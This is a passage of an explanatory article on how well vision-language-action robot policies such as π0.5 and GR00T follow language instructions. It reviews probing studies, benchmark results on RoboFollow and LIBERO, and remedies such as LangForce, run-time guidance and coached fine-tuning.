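A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the object named in the current instruction. They paired each of the ten LIBERO scenes with six instructions, giving 60 cases, and averaged the vectors of the instruction's words at each layer. If x is this average, the probe computes a score for every object,

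scores = xᵀW + b

and chooses the object with the highest one. The researchers fitted W and b by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and left the policies' own weights unchanged. On cases held out from the fitting, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. A similar test with 36 real-world cases gave the same result.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the new target but don't reliably act on it. CLIP's vectors for "not" showed a similar gap between what a vector contains and what affects the outcome. The probe only weakly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion, though, because it reads the vectors of the words that name the object. Each LIBERO object is also the target in six scenes, always with the same sentence, so a held-out case could have the same text as a case used to fit the probe. The probe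 could then succeed by recognising the sentence, and might do so even with vectors from a network with random weights.

Even a perfect probe can't show that the policy connects "milk" with the carton in the image, or that the word influences the robot's movements, as Jiang and colleagues state. Testing for influence would require changing the internal vectors, for example by replacing the part that encodes "ketchup" with the part that encodes "milk", and checking whether the robot moves differently. Researchers did something similar with Othello-GPT when they altered its internal record of the board.

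### What changes during fine-tuning

The same vectors are better evidence of how robot training changes a policy. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5's instruction vectors cluster by requested object, so the vectors for "milk" in different scenes are close together. After fine-tuning, the vectors in the middle layers cluster mainly by scene.

Jiang and colleagues measured this by splitting the vectors into 12 components and calculating how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the target could. Fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the target's share in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. One would expect this if training rewards the policy for recognising scenes. They did not test whether the shift causes the wrong choices.

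They also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action network's input through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 2% on RoboTwin and 10% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was about 12% to 23%. They describe these shares as weak, but a small share can still matter if it contains the one word that determines the target. The measure doesn't track behaviour closely either. Random sentences reduced π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was more than ten times as high on LIBERO.

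In one example, when "tomato sauce" was changed to "BBQ sauce", the attention from the new words still fell on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. If this is common, the policy has learned to link that position in the sentence to an object in the scene, regardless of which word is there.

### Choosing the wrong task or doing it badly

RoboFollow's 75 training tasks share only six kinds of starting scene, so the instruction is needed from the start to identify the task. Given the scene, it supplies 3.78 bits of information, about as much as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. The tasks cover spatial relations, properties such as colour and shape, the path of a movement, and simple logic such as "first A, then B" or "not A".

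Guo and colleagues give each attempt two scores. The intent score measures whether the robot tries to do the right thing at each stage, for example by reaching for the correct block, even if it drops it. The execution score measures whether it physically completes that stage. A fifth of the score also depends on the robot not doing anything unrelated once it has finished. The researchers test each policy under familiar conditions, with the objects' positions swapped, with new combinations of familiar words, and with both changes. These are the average scores over the four groups of tasks:

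| Policy and score | Familiar | Positions swapped | New combinations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, intent | 92% | 56% | 39% | 36% |
| π0.5, execution | 90% | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| π0.5 with an empty instruction, intent | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.6, intent | 64% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Motus (a world-action model), intent | 68% | 30% | 24% | 26% |

π0.5's execution score stays close to its intent score, so most of its failures come from attempting the wrong thing. The empty-instruction result shows that it really does use language under familiar conditions. But swapping the objects' positions lowers its intent score to 56%, which suggests that it partly learned to associate each sentence with a place. Its predecessor π0 is an extreme case. On the spatial tasks, its intent score fell from 98% to zero when the objects changed places.

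The policy often fails when an instruction combines familiar words and movements in a way that wasn't in its training. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions also involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

### Remedies

Lian and colleagues regard better data as the long-term solution. If the same kitchen appears with several tasks, a policy has to use the words to match the demonstrations. This works for trained instructions in RoboFollow's familiar conditions, but it doesn't by itself produce a policy that can handle new combinations. Researchers can also add alternative instructions and matching actions to existing recordings, as the CAST method does for navigation.

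LangForce instead changes the training objective to get more out of existing data. The idea is to reward

log [ π(a | o, l) / p(a | o) ]

which is zero when the instruction makes no difference to the policy. In a made-up case, if a policy that sees only the image reaches for the mug with probability 0.5 and the instruction raises this to 0.9, the value is log 1.8, or about 0.59.

To estimate this, Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable vectors that summarise the information the action network uses. The vision-language model processes its input in order, so vectors placed before the instruction can use only the image, while vectors placed after it can also use the words. Training compares the two arrangements and rewards summaries that help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. Only the second arrangement controls the robot, so the method adds no computation at run time.

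On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data, the method raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. The 64 vectors alone accounted for 2.3 points of this gain. On RoboCasa, it raised the rate from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 without the method. Better control could also raise these success rates, so they are less direct evidence of instruction following than a target-replacement test would be.

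Guo and colleagues tested this objective and several other remedies on RoboFollow's tasks about colours, shapes and actions. The intent scores were:

| Policy | Familiar | Positions swapped | New combinations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one wording per task | 93% | 73% | 32% | 42% |
| π0.5, three wordings per task | 94% | 76% | 38% | 46% |
| π0.5, five wordings per task | 93% | 79% | 32% | 53% |
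| π0.5 with guidance of 1.2 | 56% | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| π0.5 with guidance of 1.5 | 44% | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen-GR00T | 68% | 6% | 31% | 15% |
| Qwen-GR00T with LangForce | 65% | 6% | 19% | 0% |

More wordings helped when the positions changed but didn't consistently help with new combinations. LangForce gave no benefit here. Its objective is designed to stop a policy from relying on the scene alone, which these training data already prevent. Guo and colleagues also point out that the objective doesn't directly teach the policy how words combine.

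Guidance is a way to strengthen the instruction at run time. The program predicts the movements once without the instruction (a₀) and once with it (a₁), then uses

a₀ + w(a₁ − a₀)

A w of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates whatever the instruction changed. In these tests, a larger w made the policy perform worse and move erratically. Guo and colleagues explain that without an instruction, the policy's prediction is only a guess among many tasks, so the difference between the two predictions is mostly noise. Guidance might work better where the scene suggests one clear default.

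A vision-language model that answers questions about a scene well does not necessarily make a good robot policy. Qwen3-VL, the base model of Qwen-GR00T, correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in these scenes, while PaliGemma answered one and the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three. Qwen-GR00T still did worse than π0.5 in every condition, and training it on questions and answers alongside the robot data didn't fix this.

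### When policies do follow instructions

Under familiar conditions, the best policies follow instructions reliably even when the scene allows many tasks. All four of Jiang's policies completed at least 97% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, which a policy without instructions almost always fails. On RoboFollow, π0.5, π0 and ACoT-VLA all had average intent scores above 90% under familiar conditions. SHIFTT had already shown that an agent trained in scenes with several possible targets can handle new names for those targets. Guo and colleagues mention that a newer model, π0.7, reportedly follows instructions better with more varied data and more detailed prompts.

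There is also evidence that instructions can redirect a robot partway through a task. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a VLA and a world-action model on long simulated kitchen tasks. They collected 500 situations in which a robot had stalled. In each one, they replaced the overall instruction with the correct next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." The robots then completed that step 4.6 times as often.

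The meaning of the new instruction mattered, since rewording the original instruction made little difference and naming the wrong step lowered the chance of finishing the task. The right instruction raised that chance by only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%, so most stalled robots stayed stuck.

Tao and colleagues then had a vision-language model choose each next step from a list, based on the camera images. With this guidance, the world-action model completed 29% of the attempts it had failed alone. But its overall success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, so it must also have failed many attempts it had completed without guidance.

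The coach was more useful as a source of training data. The researchers kept only the successful coached attempts, labelled them with the original overall instruction and fine-tuned the policy on them. The new policy, running without a coach, succeeded 56.8% of the time in unfamiliar kitchens. This rose to 59.3% when the coach that produced the training data had read object positions from the simulator. Fine-tuning on the same amount of extra human demonstrations gave 49.4%, and on the policy's own successes 51.9%.

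This training improved the policy by changing only the part of the model that predicts video, not the network that produces movements. Some developers now build the planning step into the system. LingBot-VA 2.0 (*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, 2026) has a vision-language planner that divides a long goal into subtasks for the policy. Each subtask is closer to the short instructions used in training, but the policy still has to pick the named object when the scene suggests another.
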